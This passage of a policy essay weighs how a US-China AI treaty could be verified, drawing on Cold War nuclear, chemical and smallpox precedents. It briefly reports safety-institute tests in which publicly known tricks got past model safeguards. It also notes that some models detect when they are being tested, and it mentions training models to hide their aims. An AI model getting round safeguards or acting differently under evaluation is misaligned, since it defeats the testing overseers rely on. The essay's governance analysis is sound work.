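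Most of what the experiment revealed about compliance came from the data the two sides exchanged. On 28 June each had given the other the yields and geology of five past tests. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger on a distant seismometer than an American one of the same size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had already traced the accusations of Soviet cheating to a failure to allow for this. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the US government did apply a correction, but only about half of what the seismic data suggested. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The exchanged data may have helped change its mind, but earlier reviews had also found no technical basis for the charge.

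The Senate approved ratification in September 1990, and Soviet scientists measured an American test on site in 1992. Mikhailov thought personal contact with American physicists was the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He had once sat on a committee that picked American cities as targets, and he told Eilers that being able to put faces to them made a difference.

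For AI, the closest equivalent would be two teams that run their own tests on the same declared model and then compare results. They would need to agree on an acceptable margin of error before seeing the results, because a model near a danger threshold could pass one side's test and fail the other's. These tests would provide no information about undeclared models. Van der Vink and Paine make the same point about CORRTEX, which could not detect secret explosions because technicians had to prepare the site in advance.

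### The weapons laboratories and the science centre in Moscow

The friendships formed in Nevada and Geneva outlasted the Soviet Union. In February 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other, and in October Los Alamos signed its first contracts with Arzamas-16, the closed city where Soviet scientists had built their first atomic bomb. The two laboratories ran their first joint experiment at Arzamas-16 in September 1993, a second series at Los Alamos that October, and six more series in 1994 and 1995. The researchers mostly studied very strong magnetic fields, an unclassified subject that both laboratories knew well.

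In June 1994 the laboratories began to work together on protecting and accounting for nuclear materials. By 1996 this programme had grown from $2 million to $45 million and from one Russian institute to eight. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, thought the trust built during the physics experiments had made it possible.

Two decades later Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, judged that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex had come true. Nobody stole or sold a weapon, and few specialists took their knowledge abroad. Hecker helped create the programme, so he is not a neutral judge, and better pay or stricter policing in Russia may also have contributed. Still, the joint work clearly improved security at Russian sites, though it provided much less information about compliance. An American who helped install sensors at a storage site could see whether the site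 was hard to break into, but not whether Russia was keeping its arms control promises elsewhere.

The Russians also had strong financial reasons to cooperate that China would lack today, since its AI laboratories have no comparable need for American money. Russian budgets were collapsing, and the Los Alamos participants believed that working with a famous American laboratory helped the Russians win money from their own government. When American funds failed to arrive in 1993, the Russians complained that Washington was pushing them toward China.

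The contacts ended after the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014. Both governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences. According to Hecker, Washington was still willing to work on security but would not approve work on science or nuclear energy, while Moscow wanted scientific cooperation and had lost interest in security work at its own nuclear complex. A joint AI laboratory could break down in the same way if one country mainly wanted to learn from the research and the other mainly wanted to monitor its partner.

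The International Science and Technology Center paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own countries, so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed its founding agreement in November 1992, and it opened in Moscow in March 1994. Its funders spent more than $800 million on projects. One person who vetted proposals recalls in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2023) that he "could tell immediately what projects were possible and what were not". This vetting protected secrets, but it also excluded the work that would have been most informative.

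The centre helped with employment. In 2005 the political scientist Deborah Yarsike Ball and the sociologist Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in a state such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But the US General Accounting Office noted in 2001 that scientists on the centre's projects could keep their jobs at their institutes and continue to do research for their own government. Funding part of a scientist's time did not let the centre see what they did with the rest.

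Western partners gained access to some institutes that had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme, including Vector in Siberia. This access was the closest the centre came to checking compliance, but it covered only sites that Russia was willing to open. The Defence Ministry's own biological laboratories stayed closed. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal, which took effect in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. Russia no longer needed the money, and the centre had little else to offer it.

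### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

By early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues counted AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. All of these, along with Australia, Kenya and South Korea, belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The table, based on the institutes' own reports, covers the network's first three joint exercises and two joint British-American tests.

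| Report | What the institutes tested | Who took part | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: academic knowledge, invented answers, several languages | Network members, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Small differences in method can change the results |
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet: biology, hacking, software, safeguards | United States and Britain | Publicly known tricks got past most of the safeguards tested |
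| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1: biology, hacking, software | United States and Britain | o1 solved 45% of the American institute's hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages | Network members, led by Singapore and Japan | Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, hacking | Network members, led by Singapore and Britain | Testers had to examine an agent's steps as well as its final result |

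China took part in none of these. Mandarin and Cantonese were among the ten languages, but no Chinese institute joined the exercise. China formed its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, and the association does not belong to the network. When the American institute evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek later that year, it worked alone, using weights DeepSeek had published.

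These exercises were useful for comparing methods. If close allies get different scores from the same model because they set up a test differently, rivals will accuse each other of rigging it. An agreement would therefore need shared test procedures, which the network has begun to work out. But the institutes mostly ran their tests on their own premises and then compared results. In the British-American tests, each institute ran separate experiments on a model that the developer had volunteered. Nobody spent months working in the other country's laboratory or saw what its researchers did with the rest of their time. The joint tests are therefore little evidence of whether a mixed team can catch its host cheating.

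### An institute modelled on IIASA

The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes an International AI Safety Institute that the United States and China would fund together and staff with leading researchers from around the world. The model is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which the two Cold War blocs founded near Vienna in 1972. Its researchers study problems such as energy and population. In a weaker version, each country would fund safety grants at home and the two would hold a yearly conference.

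Anthony De Luca-Baratta, who wrote the proposal, argues that it requires little trust, because most alignment research appears in public journals and the institute would have few secrets to steal. He adds that espionage never became a major problem at IIASA, because it did no secret work. This is too optimistic, since the Reagan administration withdrew American government support in 1982 partly because it suspected Soviet spying. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership and IIASA survived, which also shows that an open institution can outlast a dispute between its sponsors.

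The same openness limits what such an institute could do for a treaty. Exempt research matters because some of it is dangerous to publish. If the institute trained a model to test how well it could hack, it would have weights and methods worth stealing, and the argument from openness would no longer apply. If it did only publishable work, the dangerous experiments would stay in national laboratories, where its staff would not see them.

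An IIASA-style institute could still be a good first step. The weapons laboratories built trust by working together on open physics before they turned to nuclear materials, and an AI institute could let American and Chinese researchers get to know one another in the same way. Governments could later recruit these researchers for mixed teams. Governments would also learn, at low risk, how the two sides handle pay, leadership and recalls.

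### Whether joint staff would report cheating

Supporters of mixed teams can point out that insiders have exposed some of the worst treaty violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the convention that banned them, and how defectors exposed the programme. The convention had no inspections. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, left for the United States in 1992.

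Both men were Soviet citizens, and both talked only after they had left the country. By then the programme had run for well over a decade with thousands of employees, most of whom never told the outside world about it. A foreign colleague has some advantages over them. She isn't betraying her own country, she has a home to return to, she has no family within reach of the host's police, and her government wants to know what she sees.

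A visiting researcher depends on the host for her access to the work, and usually for her visa and housing. If she reports a violation, a project she may have spent years on will probably stop, and the host may punish the local colleague it suspects of helping her. She may also have contributed to the forbidden work before she understood its purpose, in which case her report would incriminate her.

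Her own government could be just as much of a problem. It might tell her to stay quiet because it wants a trade deal or prefers to keep watching the violation in secret. It might also press her to spy or exaggerate, as it might an observer. If the host found out, it would have a good excuse to exclude every foreigner on the team.

Friendship does not guarantee candour either. Fowler met Alexander Pavlovskii, the Soviet physicist whose generator Los Alamos had copied, at a conference in 1982, and the two became good friends. Fowler learned only in 1989, seven years later, that Pavlovskii worked in a secret weapons city. Fowler says they enjoyed exchanging ideas even though, or perhaps because, each was trying to get information from the other. They met at conferences and did not share a laboratory, so a daily colleague would have noticed more.

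Larger teams help only if their members can act independently. Suppose each of five foreigners has a 20% chance of noticing a diversion and reporting it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five take orders from the same embassy and it tells them to keep quiet, the probability falls to roughly zero, however many foreigners the laboratory employs. Much the same happens if the host keeps all five out of the room where the diversion takes place.

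Regular interviews would make reporting safer. If the technical body interviewed every team member, local and foreign, outside the host country every few months, nobody would have to request a meeting to report something. The host would know that someone had talked but could not easily tell who. It could still refuse to let its own citizens travel, or send a minder with them, so the agreement would have to treat either as grounds for suspending the exemption. The interview notes should go to both governments and the technical body at the same time, so that the interviewee's own government could not suppress an inconvenient report.

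## Putting all exempt research in one international facility

A mixed team in a national laboratory would still work on the host's premises, under rules that let the host do dangerous research if it calls the research safety work. An international facility could remove that excuse if the parties did all exempt research there and banned it everywhere else. An inspector who found the same work at another site would then not need to ask what it was for.

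### The case for exclusivity

The argument rests on four premises:

- The parties can describe the dangerous work precisely enough to write it into a treaty.
- One facility can do all the work of this kind that anyone legitimately needs.
- The treaty bans the work everywhere else.
- Inspectors who come across the work elsewhere can recognise it.

If all of these hold, any such work outside the facility is a violation, whatever the people doing it intended. Under national exemptions, a state caught training a model to hack can present a research plan, and inspectors have to decide whether to believe it. Allowing exempt research only at the facility would make a hidden site much harder to justify, though it would not help inspectors find one.

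It is hard to keep a ban free of exceptions. The MIRI draft, for example, has carve-outs for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so a developer might tell an inspector that a very large training run was for a car. The inspector could probably check this, because driving systems learn mostly from camera footage and general models mostly from text and code. A medical model trained on millions of journal articles would be harder to tell from a general one.

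One facility could not do all the legitimate work either. To test whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, the testers have to know which of its answers are right. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping other states acquire such weapons, and the United States and China do not share their designs with each other. Those tests would have to stay in national weapons laboratories, under an exception to the ban. The exception would do little harm if it covered only questioning an existing model, because the laboratory would then have no excuse for training one.

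The most doubtful premise is the one about recognition, which depends on the precision of the treaty's description. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) relies heavily on this premise. It proposes a facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Member states would make cloud companies block any training run outside the facility that exceeded a set size, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. It argues that this would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs.

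That is too optimistic, because a government that wanted to cheat would use its own machines. Even in a commercial data centre, an inspector could learn little from the chips alone. A thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about eleven days, and 100,000 of them could do it in under three hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips may spend most of its time answering customers' questions, but a model in reinforcement learning also spends much of its time producing answers, so the two uses can look alike from outside. An inspector would need the logs or the code to establish that the weights were changing, though that is still easier than judging what the training was for.

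Small experiments are harder to classify. Training an openly published model to hide its aims takes fairly little computing power. A security company that trains a model to find flaws in its customers' software would run much the same code as a laboratory that measures hacking ability. The treaty would either close down a useful industry or leave such companies alone, in which case inspectors would again have to judge the purpose of the work.

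Inspectors could more easily recognise a particular model. The facility could register every set of weights it held, and a copy on any outside computer would itself be a violation. Further training changes the weights, so inspectors could not rely on an exact match, but a lightly altered copy would still closely resemble the original.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that computing power may become a poor guide to an AI system's ability as algorithms improve, so they propose lowering the threshold over time. At the rate of progress the MIRI team cites, many universities and ordinary companies would exceed the lowered threshold in a little over four years, and the parties would have to ban their work or make exceptions for it.

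The facility's own research could speed this up. Hausenloy and colleagues expect it to look for ways to get the same ability from smaller models, which would be easier to understand. They warn that if such a method leaked, other developers could use it to make the largest models much more capable. It would also let anyone breaking the rules do more while staying below the threshold.

Exclusivity would therefore help most with large training runs and registered weights, much less with small experiments, and hardly at all with methods.

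### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

The argument dates back to the start of nuclear arms control. In January 1946 the American government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, led its board of consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The result was the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

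The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that inspection alone would not work. A country that mines uranium and builds reactors for electricity takes many of the same steps it would take to build bombs, so inspectors would have to argue about intentions with governments that had strong reasons to hide them. Its first principle was therefore that nations should not be free to carry out "intrinsically dangerous activities" themselves.

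*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving that work to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would control raw materials, build and run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on explosives. Nations could do other research and run the safer kinds of power reactor under licence. The authority would keep some inspectors, mainly to look for secret mining. Their job would be fairly simple, because any uranium mine not run by the authority would be a violation.

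The authority was also meant to do its own research, partly so that its staff would know the latest methods and could recognise them elsewhere. An AI facility would have the same advantage over an agency that only inspects. People who train models every day are more likely to notice that a supposed weather model is really a language model.

The line between safe and dangerous work was hard to draw in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report suggested that the authority could *denature* bomb material by mixing in another form of the same element, which would make it hard to use in a weapon. Nations could then use the mixture in their reactors. A group of scientists soon had to correct public misunderstanding about how much safety this would give. In 1962 the United States exploded a test bomb made with plutonium that the Department of Energy later described as reactor-grade, meaning it contained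 a good deal of the form that was supposed to spoil it. An AI treaty could make the same mistake if it classed some kind of training as harmless and let nations do it themselves.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but loosened the demand for ownership to "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. He also added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would wait until the control system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had.

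Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing controls. His government refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the Americans could usually count on a majority. It also objected to a foreign authority that would own or manage part of the Soviet economy and survey Soviet territory for uranium. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and stop its project while the United States still had bombs.

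Stalin may not have wanted any agreement, since he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days earlier. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

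The dispute over timing would probably come up again in any negotiation over an AI facility. A country that thought it was behind would have to hand over its most advanced research while its rival still had better models and more people who knew how to build them. Both countries would have to move their models and staff in at the same time, and even then the leader would keep its experience.

### Nerve agents and smallpox

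Governments have since adopted two narrower arrangements that confine dangerous work to a few sites. Unlike the 1946 plan, neither involves international ownership.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets states make small amounts of banned agents to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The strictest rules apply to its Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. For permitted purposes, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must normally make them at a *single small-scale facility*, a site the state itself chooses and approves. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres.

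The convention allows three exceptions:

- One other facility in each state may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes.
- Further facilities may each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, with the state's approval.
- Laboratories may each make less than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, but not for protection, and need not declare it.

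The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the declared facilities. Wasil and colleagues note that it can also send inspectors to any member state to look for banned production elsewhere.

A Schedule 1 chemical found outside the declared sites is easy to interpret, mostly because of how chemicals are chosen for that list. The criteria, reproduced in *Annexure on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, include having "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Half a tonne of sarin in a pesticide factory therefore has no innocent explanation. AI chips would be harder to interpret, because a thousand of them could be in a data centre for many innocent reasons.

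The rules for smallpox are stricter, partly because of a laboratory accident. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox that she probably caught from a laboratory on the floor below. Over the next few years, other laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up. Only two now have permission to keep the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and Vector, the former Soviet weapons institute in Siberia. Their governments own and run them. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both every two years, and a WHO committee reviews their research with the virus.

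The smallpox virus has a known genetic sequence, so a laboratory can identify it with near certainty. In July 2014 a worker clearing out a cold-storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found forgotten vials of smallpox that apparently dated from 1954. Nobody had to establish why the laboratory had kept them, because only two sites, in Atlanta and Siberia, were allowed to hold the virus. The CDC later destroyed the vials in front of WHO observers. The WHO's visits to the two permitted sites could not have uncovered them.

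A state that hosts the lawful stock may also keep a secret one. Ken Alibek, a Soviet defector, claimed that his country was producing smallpox as a weapon while the WHO trusted a Moscow institute with one of the official collections. Holding all known samples also becomes less useful once someone can make new ones. In 2017 a Canadian team reported that it had assembled horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Better algorithms could create a similar problem for AI, since a state would not need to steal a model that it could cheaply train from scratch.

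### Three designs for an AI facility

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on two large scientific collaborations, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. The project would bring leading researchers together but leave everyone else free to do the same work. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and the project would need models from companies like these.

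The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has a more restrictive proposal. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. States could regulate the lowest tier as they liked, and would license the second under common standards. Third-tier systems could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build fourth-tier systems until better safeguards existed.

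*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) develops the idea of this laboratory further. It compares the laboratory with a national crash programme to build AGI and discusses leaks and emergency plans. Its models for governing the laboratory include biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. Dozens of these exist, mostly under national governments, so they offer more guidance on containment than on restricting research to a single facility.

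The table sets out the main features of the three designs. The CIGI column follows the 2024 convention.

| Feature | MAGIC | CIGI joint laboratory | AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop advanced AI safely, starting with models no more capable than existing ones | Safety research, and systems too risky for national licensing | Technical safety research |
| Exclusive | Yes, above a computing threshold | Yes, above the limit for licensed development | No |
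| Host | A neutral country, with Singapore as an example | None named | None named |
| Staff | International experts, chosen for skill, security, lack of conflicts of interest and national balance | No rules given | Leading experts, some with a second post at an AI company |
| Computing power | The only site allowed to train above the threshold, suggested as 10²⁴ FLOP | The only site allowed to train above the licensing limit | Large, but no figure given |
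| Companies' models | Would start from the largest current models, with no procedure for obtaining them | No procedure given | Through agreements with developers |
| Control of results | Vetting before release, even to member states | A political council approves which systems the laboratory builds and runs | Safety findings published, commercial inventions shared or licensed |

The AI Safety Project could do useful research, but it would not support the exclusivity argument, because a state caught with a deliberately deceptive model could reply that the project was studying one too.

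MAGIC is exclusive, but it would do more than a treaty needs. Hausenloy and colleagues want it to build increasingly capable systems, pausing whenever it cannot show that the earlier ones are safe. *Taking control* (2023), a later version of the proposal, also makes it responsible for preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. Its managers would decide whether their own models were safe enough to continue, and would also police their only possible competitors. A facility for exempt research should have a narrower mandate, and its managers should not decide whether to build anything more capable. CIGI's design comes closer to this, because its council would authorise such systems on the recommendation of a separate agency.

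Which countries join an international facility matters as much as what it is set up to do. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project with allies. Neither kind of project would let the United States see Chinese research, and both would give China a strong rival to worry about. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, instead want the two countries to jointly back one laboratory. Of these plans, theirs is the only one that could replace exempt research in both countries.

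### Theft, accidents and seizure by the host

A single facility would hold the weights, training methods and test results that intelligence services most want. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. An international facility would have to get that help from governments that might want to steal from it themselves.

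Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate the facility from the internet, divide its research into separate compartments, and monitor the scientists' private lives. As evidence that such secrecy can work, they point out that about 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, without revealing what it was for. The project is a poor example because it kept its secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union, the main American rival after the war. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, both passed bomb secrets to the Soviets, who closely copied the American plutonium bomb for their first test.

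Having fewer sites makes an accident less likely if each site is equally safe. Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance per year of letting a dangerous model escape, and the chances are independent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one escape is about 10% with one laboratory and 63% with ten. But a larger facility would hold more models and give more people access to them, so its own risk might be well above 1%. Replacing ten sites with one reduces the overall risk only if the parties spend the money saved on the other nine on protecting the one that remains.

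The host government could also seize the facility. The 1946 committee planned to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country could gain a decisive lead by taking those on its own soil. Its members expected a seizure to be a clear sign of hostile intent that would give other countries time to respond. A single AI site cannot be spread among countries, and its seizure would give them less time to respond. A country that seized a uranium plant still had to make the bombs, but it could run a seized AI model the same day. Bombing the site would not help if someone had already sent a copy of the model's weights elsewhere.

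Hausenloy and colleagues would address this by putting the facility in a neutral place, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore would probably gain little by seizing it, since the two largest AI powers would both retaliate. It might have more trouble resisting pressure from one of them to let in a few engineers secretly. If the parties divided the encryption key for the stored weights among several governments, as a mixed team might, a host that took the machines could not read the weights. The parties would still have to shut down any running models quickly.

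The chips themselves would be less worth taking. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, ample for many safety experiments. A great power would already own many more chips than that, but a small host country might not, which is an argument for a modest facility. Alternatively, the parties could keep the computers in another country and connect the two sites by an encrypted line. Neither host would then have everything it needed, though the line would give a thief one more place to attack.

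### Staff who go home, slow approvals and missing models

Every researcher at the facility would eventually go home, and would probably remember much of what they had learned there. Knowledge has spread this way from a multinational nuclear project. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German uranium enrichment company. He left for Pakistan in 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuge designs and suppliers, and helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

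Under the MAGIC proposal, scientists would sign secrecy agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and clauses barring them from similar work afterwards. These terms might deter a scientist from selling a method to a company, but they would not stop a government from asking its own citizen to use what she had learned, because that government would also be responsible for prosecuting her.

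Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most sensitive research. Fewer countries could then break out using the facility's methods. But the facility would also be less attractive to the countries left outside, which would have to accept a ban on their own work and trust a small group to do it for them. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that a share of the medical and economic benefits would persuade them to accept this.

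A central facility could also delay urgent work. Suppose a criminal group publishes a modified model and a government wants to know within days whether it can help make a pathogen. In CIGI's design, an agency would have to recommend any system above the licensing limit, and a political council would then have to authorise it. Approval could take until the council's next meeting even if everyone supported the project, and might take much longer if the project embarrassed a powerful member.

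States had to adjust the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar reason. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, is useful in tiny amounts for medical testing, but states had to give 30 days' notice before sending any abroad. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes an added paragraph that waives the waiting period for transfers of up to five milligrams for medical and diagnostic purposes. An AI treaty could approve a set of emergency tests in advance and guarantee that any member can start one within a day.

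Hausenloy and colleagues also admit that one institution might try too few ideas, and that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a fallback, they would accept a group of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, allows that a pooled international AI project might have several sites. Unlawful work would still be easy to spot if the treaty named every site. But each added site would bring back some of the risk of theft, and the laboratories would have to exchange dangerous results over a network or by courier.

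The facility would also need models to study, and companies might refuse to send their best. Their concern, according to Ho and colleagues, is that visiting researchers might copy a model's weights, use its answers to train an imitation, or learn enough about its design to build another. Leading companies have promised to open some models to selected researchers, but Chatham House, the British policy institute, questions how much such promises are worth without firm regulation.

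Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could do many tests without holding the weights, by sending questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. For research on the inner workings of models, which requires the weights, they propose using older, less sensitive models. Both proposals help an ordinary safety project more than they would help a treaty facility. Researchers could not learn from questions alone how dangerous a model could become after further training, which is what OpenAI wanted to know about gpt-oss. An older model may also lack the behaviour that worries people in the newest one.

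If states banned companies from doing dangerous tests themselves, they could also require the companies to hand over their models to the facility for testing. American companies would still object to sending their best work to a facility with Chinese researchers, and the US government would probably agree with them. The facility could receive the models on sealed computers that let its staff train them but not copy them, though the companies would then have to trust whoever built the computers.

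### One site for the world or one for each state

The parties could keep much of the benefit of exclusivity without building an international laboratory. They could borrow the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention and let each state do exempt research at one declared site of its own. If an American inspector found a large, otherwise banned training run anywhere else in China, it would still be a violation. She would not have to decide whether it was safety research, because the treaty would allow exempt research only at the declared site.

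However, she would have to judge purpose inside the site, and a single international facility would handle this better than a national one. A project there would need approval from people from several countries before it began, and no government could secretly give its own staff a second set of instructions for the same machines. At a national site, the host's scientists could still turn a hacking test into general training, as they could in any declared laboratory, and foreign observers or a mixed team would have to catch them.

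National sites would have other advantages. Neither country would need to give its rival a copy of its most dangerous models, and approval could take days instead of months. Seizure would not be a separate danger, since the host would control the site from the start. But that control would also make breakout easier, because a government that left the agreement would already have the weights, the chips and a practised team in one place. With an international facility, it would first have to get its people out and steal what it could.

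A limit on equipment would reduce that advantage. The chemical convention restricts the size of the vessels at a single small-scale facility, as well as the amount a state may make, so that the state cannot suddenly produce a large stock there. An AI treaty could similarly cap the number of chips. About 300 H100s running all year could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations, enough for two runs the size of gpt-oss-120b's original training. Inspectors could count 300 chips in a morning. The cap would need to fall as algorithms improved. A state with a large commercial data centre could still move the weights there during a breakout, but it would have to do so openly or risk discovery, and until then its researchers could not do much more than the agreement was meant to allow.

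For the United States and China, one capped site each is the better arrangement to try first. Neither country would have to hand its research to an institution that doesn't exist, and a large run elsewhere would still be hard to excuse. If every other country also claimed the right to a site, there could soon be many more places from which someone could steal a dangerous model. Those countries could instead share one international facility, where British, Indian or Brazilian researchers could work on models that their own governments had agreed not to hold.

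## What insiders can detect in a declared laboratory

If each state did its exempt research at one capped site, foreign observers or colleagues there would still have to notice when a hacking test turned into general training, or when a model was kept past its deletion date. Their chances of noticing depend on which records they can see, how many they have time to read, and whether the laboratory wrote down its plans in advance.

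### Records and people

The American engineer in the Chinese laboratory would have six main kinds of evidence. One is the code history, the list of changes that programming tools record automatically, with the author and time of each.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment plans | Which model, method and amount of computing power the laboratory intended to use | Whether it kept to the plan |
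| Code history | Who changed the training code, when and how | Whether the laboratory ran that version |
| Computing logs | Which jobs ran on which chips, and for how long | What a job was for |
| Model checkpoints | What the model could do at each stage of training | Which method gave it an ability |
| Staff interviews | Reasons and informal decisions that nobody wrote down | Whether the person is honest and knows the whole story |
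| Movement of files | Who copied weights, code or results, and where the copies went | What people remember |

The host keeps most of these records, so no single one proves much, but comparing them is more informative. Suppose the plan allows three days of training on hacking tasks and the log lists five. The code history shows that someone replaced half the tasks with mathematics on the third day, and the last checkpoint is much better at mathematics than the one from that day. The engineer can then ask the person who made the change why they made it. A host that wanted to hide the extra training would have to make all the records agree.

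The laboratory could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of its code to make old records harder to alter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes this option. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body rerun declared jobs to check that the declarations are accurate.

Checkpoints are hard to interpret. If a model improves more than its declared training explains, the laboratory may have used an undeclared method. But nobody can reliably predict how much a given amount of training will improve a model, and some models can now detect when someone is testing them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results may not reveal much outside the specific setting of the test. A surprising checkpoint is therefore a reason to read the code, but is weak evidence of an undeclared method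 by itself.

Interviews can explain a change that the records only document. The MIRI draft would allow a researcher's home state to oversee her interview, which protects her from bullying but may put a minder in the room. Interviews may also become less useful as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people will know in detail what happened. But the agents leave long written chains of thought, unlike human researchers.

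### Four violations, from easiest to hardest to detect

Insiders can detect an oversized training run most easily. 300 H100s running at about 40% of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for training, would need more than three months to perform 10²⁴ operations. The run would use all of the site's chips, delay every other project, and show up in the logs and the electricity use.

Work outside the approved plan is harder to detect because it uses the same chips, staff and much of the same code as the approved work. To find it, someone has to read the training tasks and code changes. Honest researchers also depart from their plans all the time, because a run crashes or a first result is puzzling. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance and the laboratory report each one when it is made. The engineer could then ignore most departures and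 concentrate on the unapproved ones.

A laboratory might also keep a model that it had promised to delete. Observers can watch the staff erase every copy on the register, but unregistered copies could still exist. The laboratory therefore has to register every copy from the start of training. If observers first see the register on deletion day, they will learn very little from watching the deletion.

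The hardest violation to detect is the use of a lawful result elsewhere. A team can run a legal experiment, keep its paperwork in order and delete the weights on time, but its members will still know, for example, that a certain order of training tasks works well. Insiders might notice that officials with no role in safety keep asking for the results, or that several people leave for the same unnamed employer once a project ends, though neither would prove a violation. If the state later used the method on monitored chips, inspectors reviewing the training code there might recognise it, but they would not see it at an undeclared site.

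A competent government that wanted to cheat would probably choose one of the less visible violations over an oversized run in front of foreign observers. A regime that is good only at counting chips would therefore mostly catch careless governments.

### How much computing can go missing

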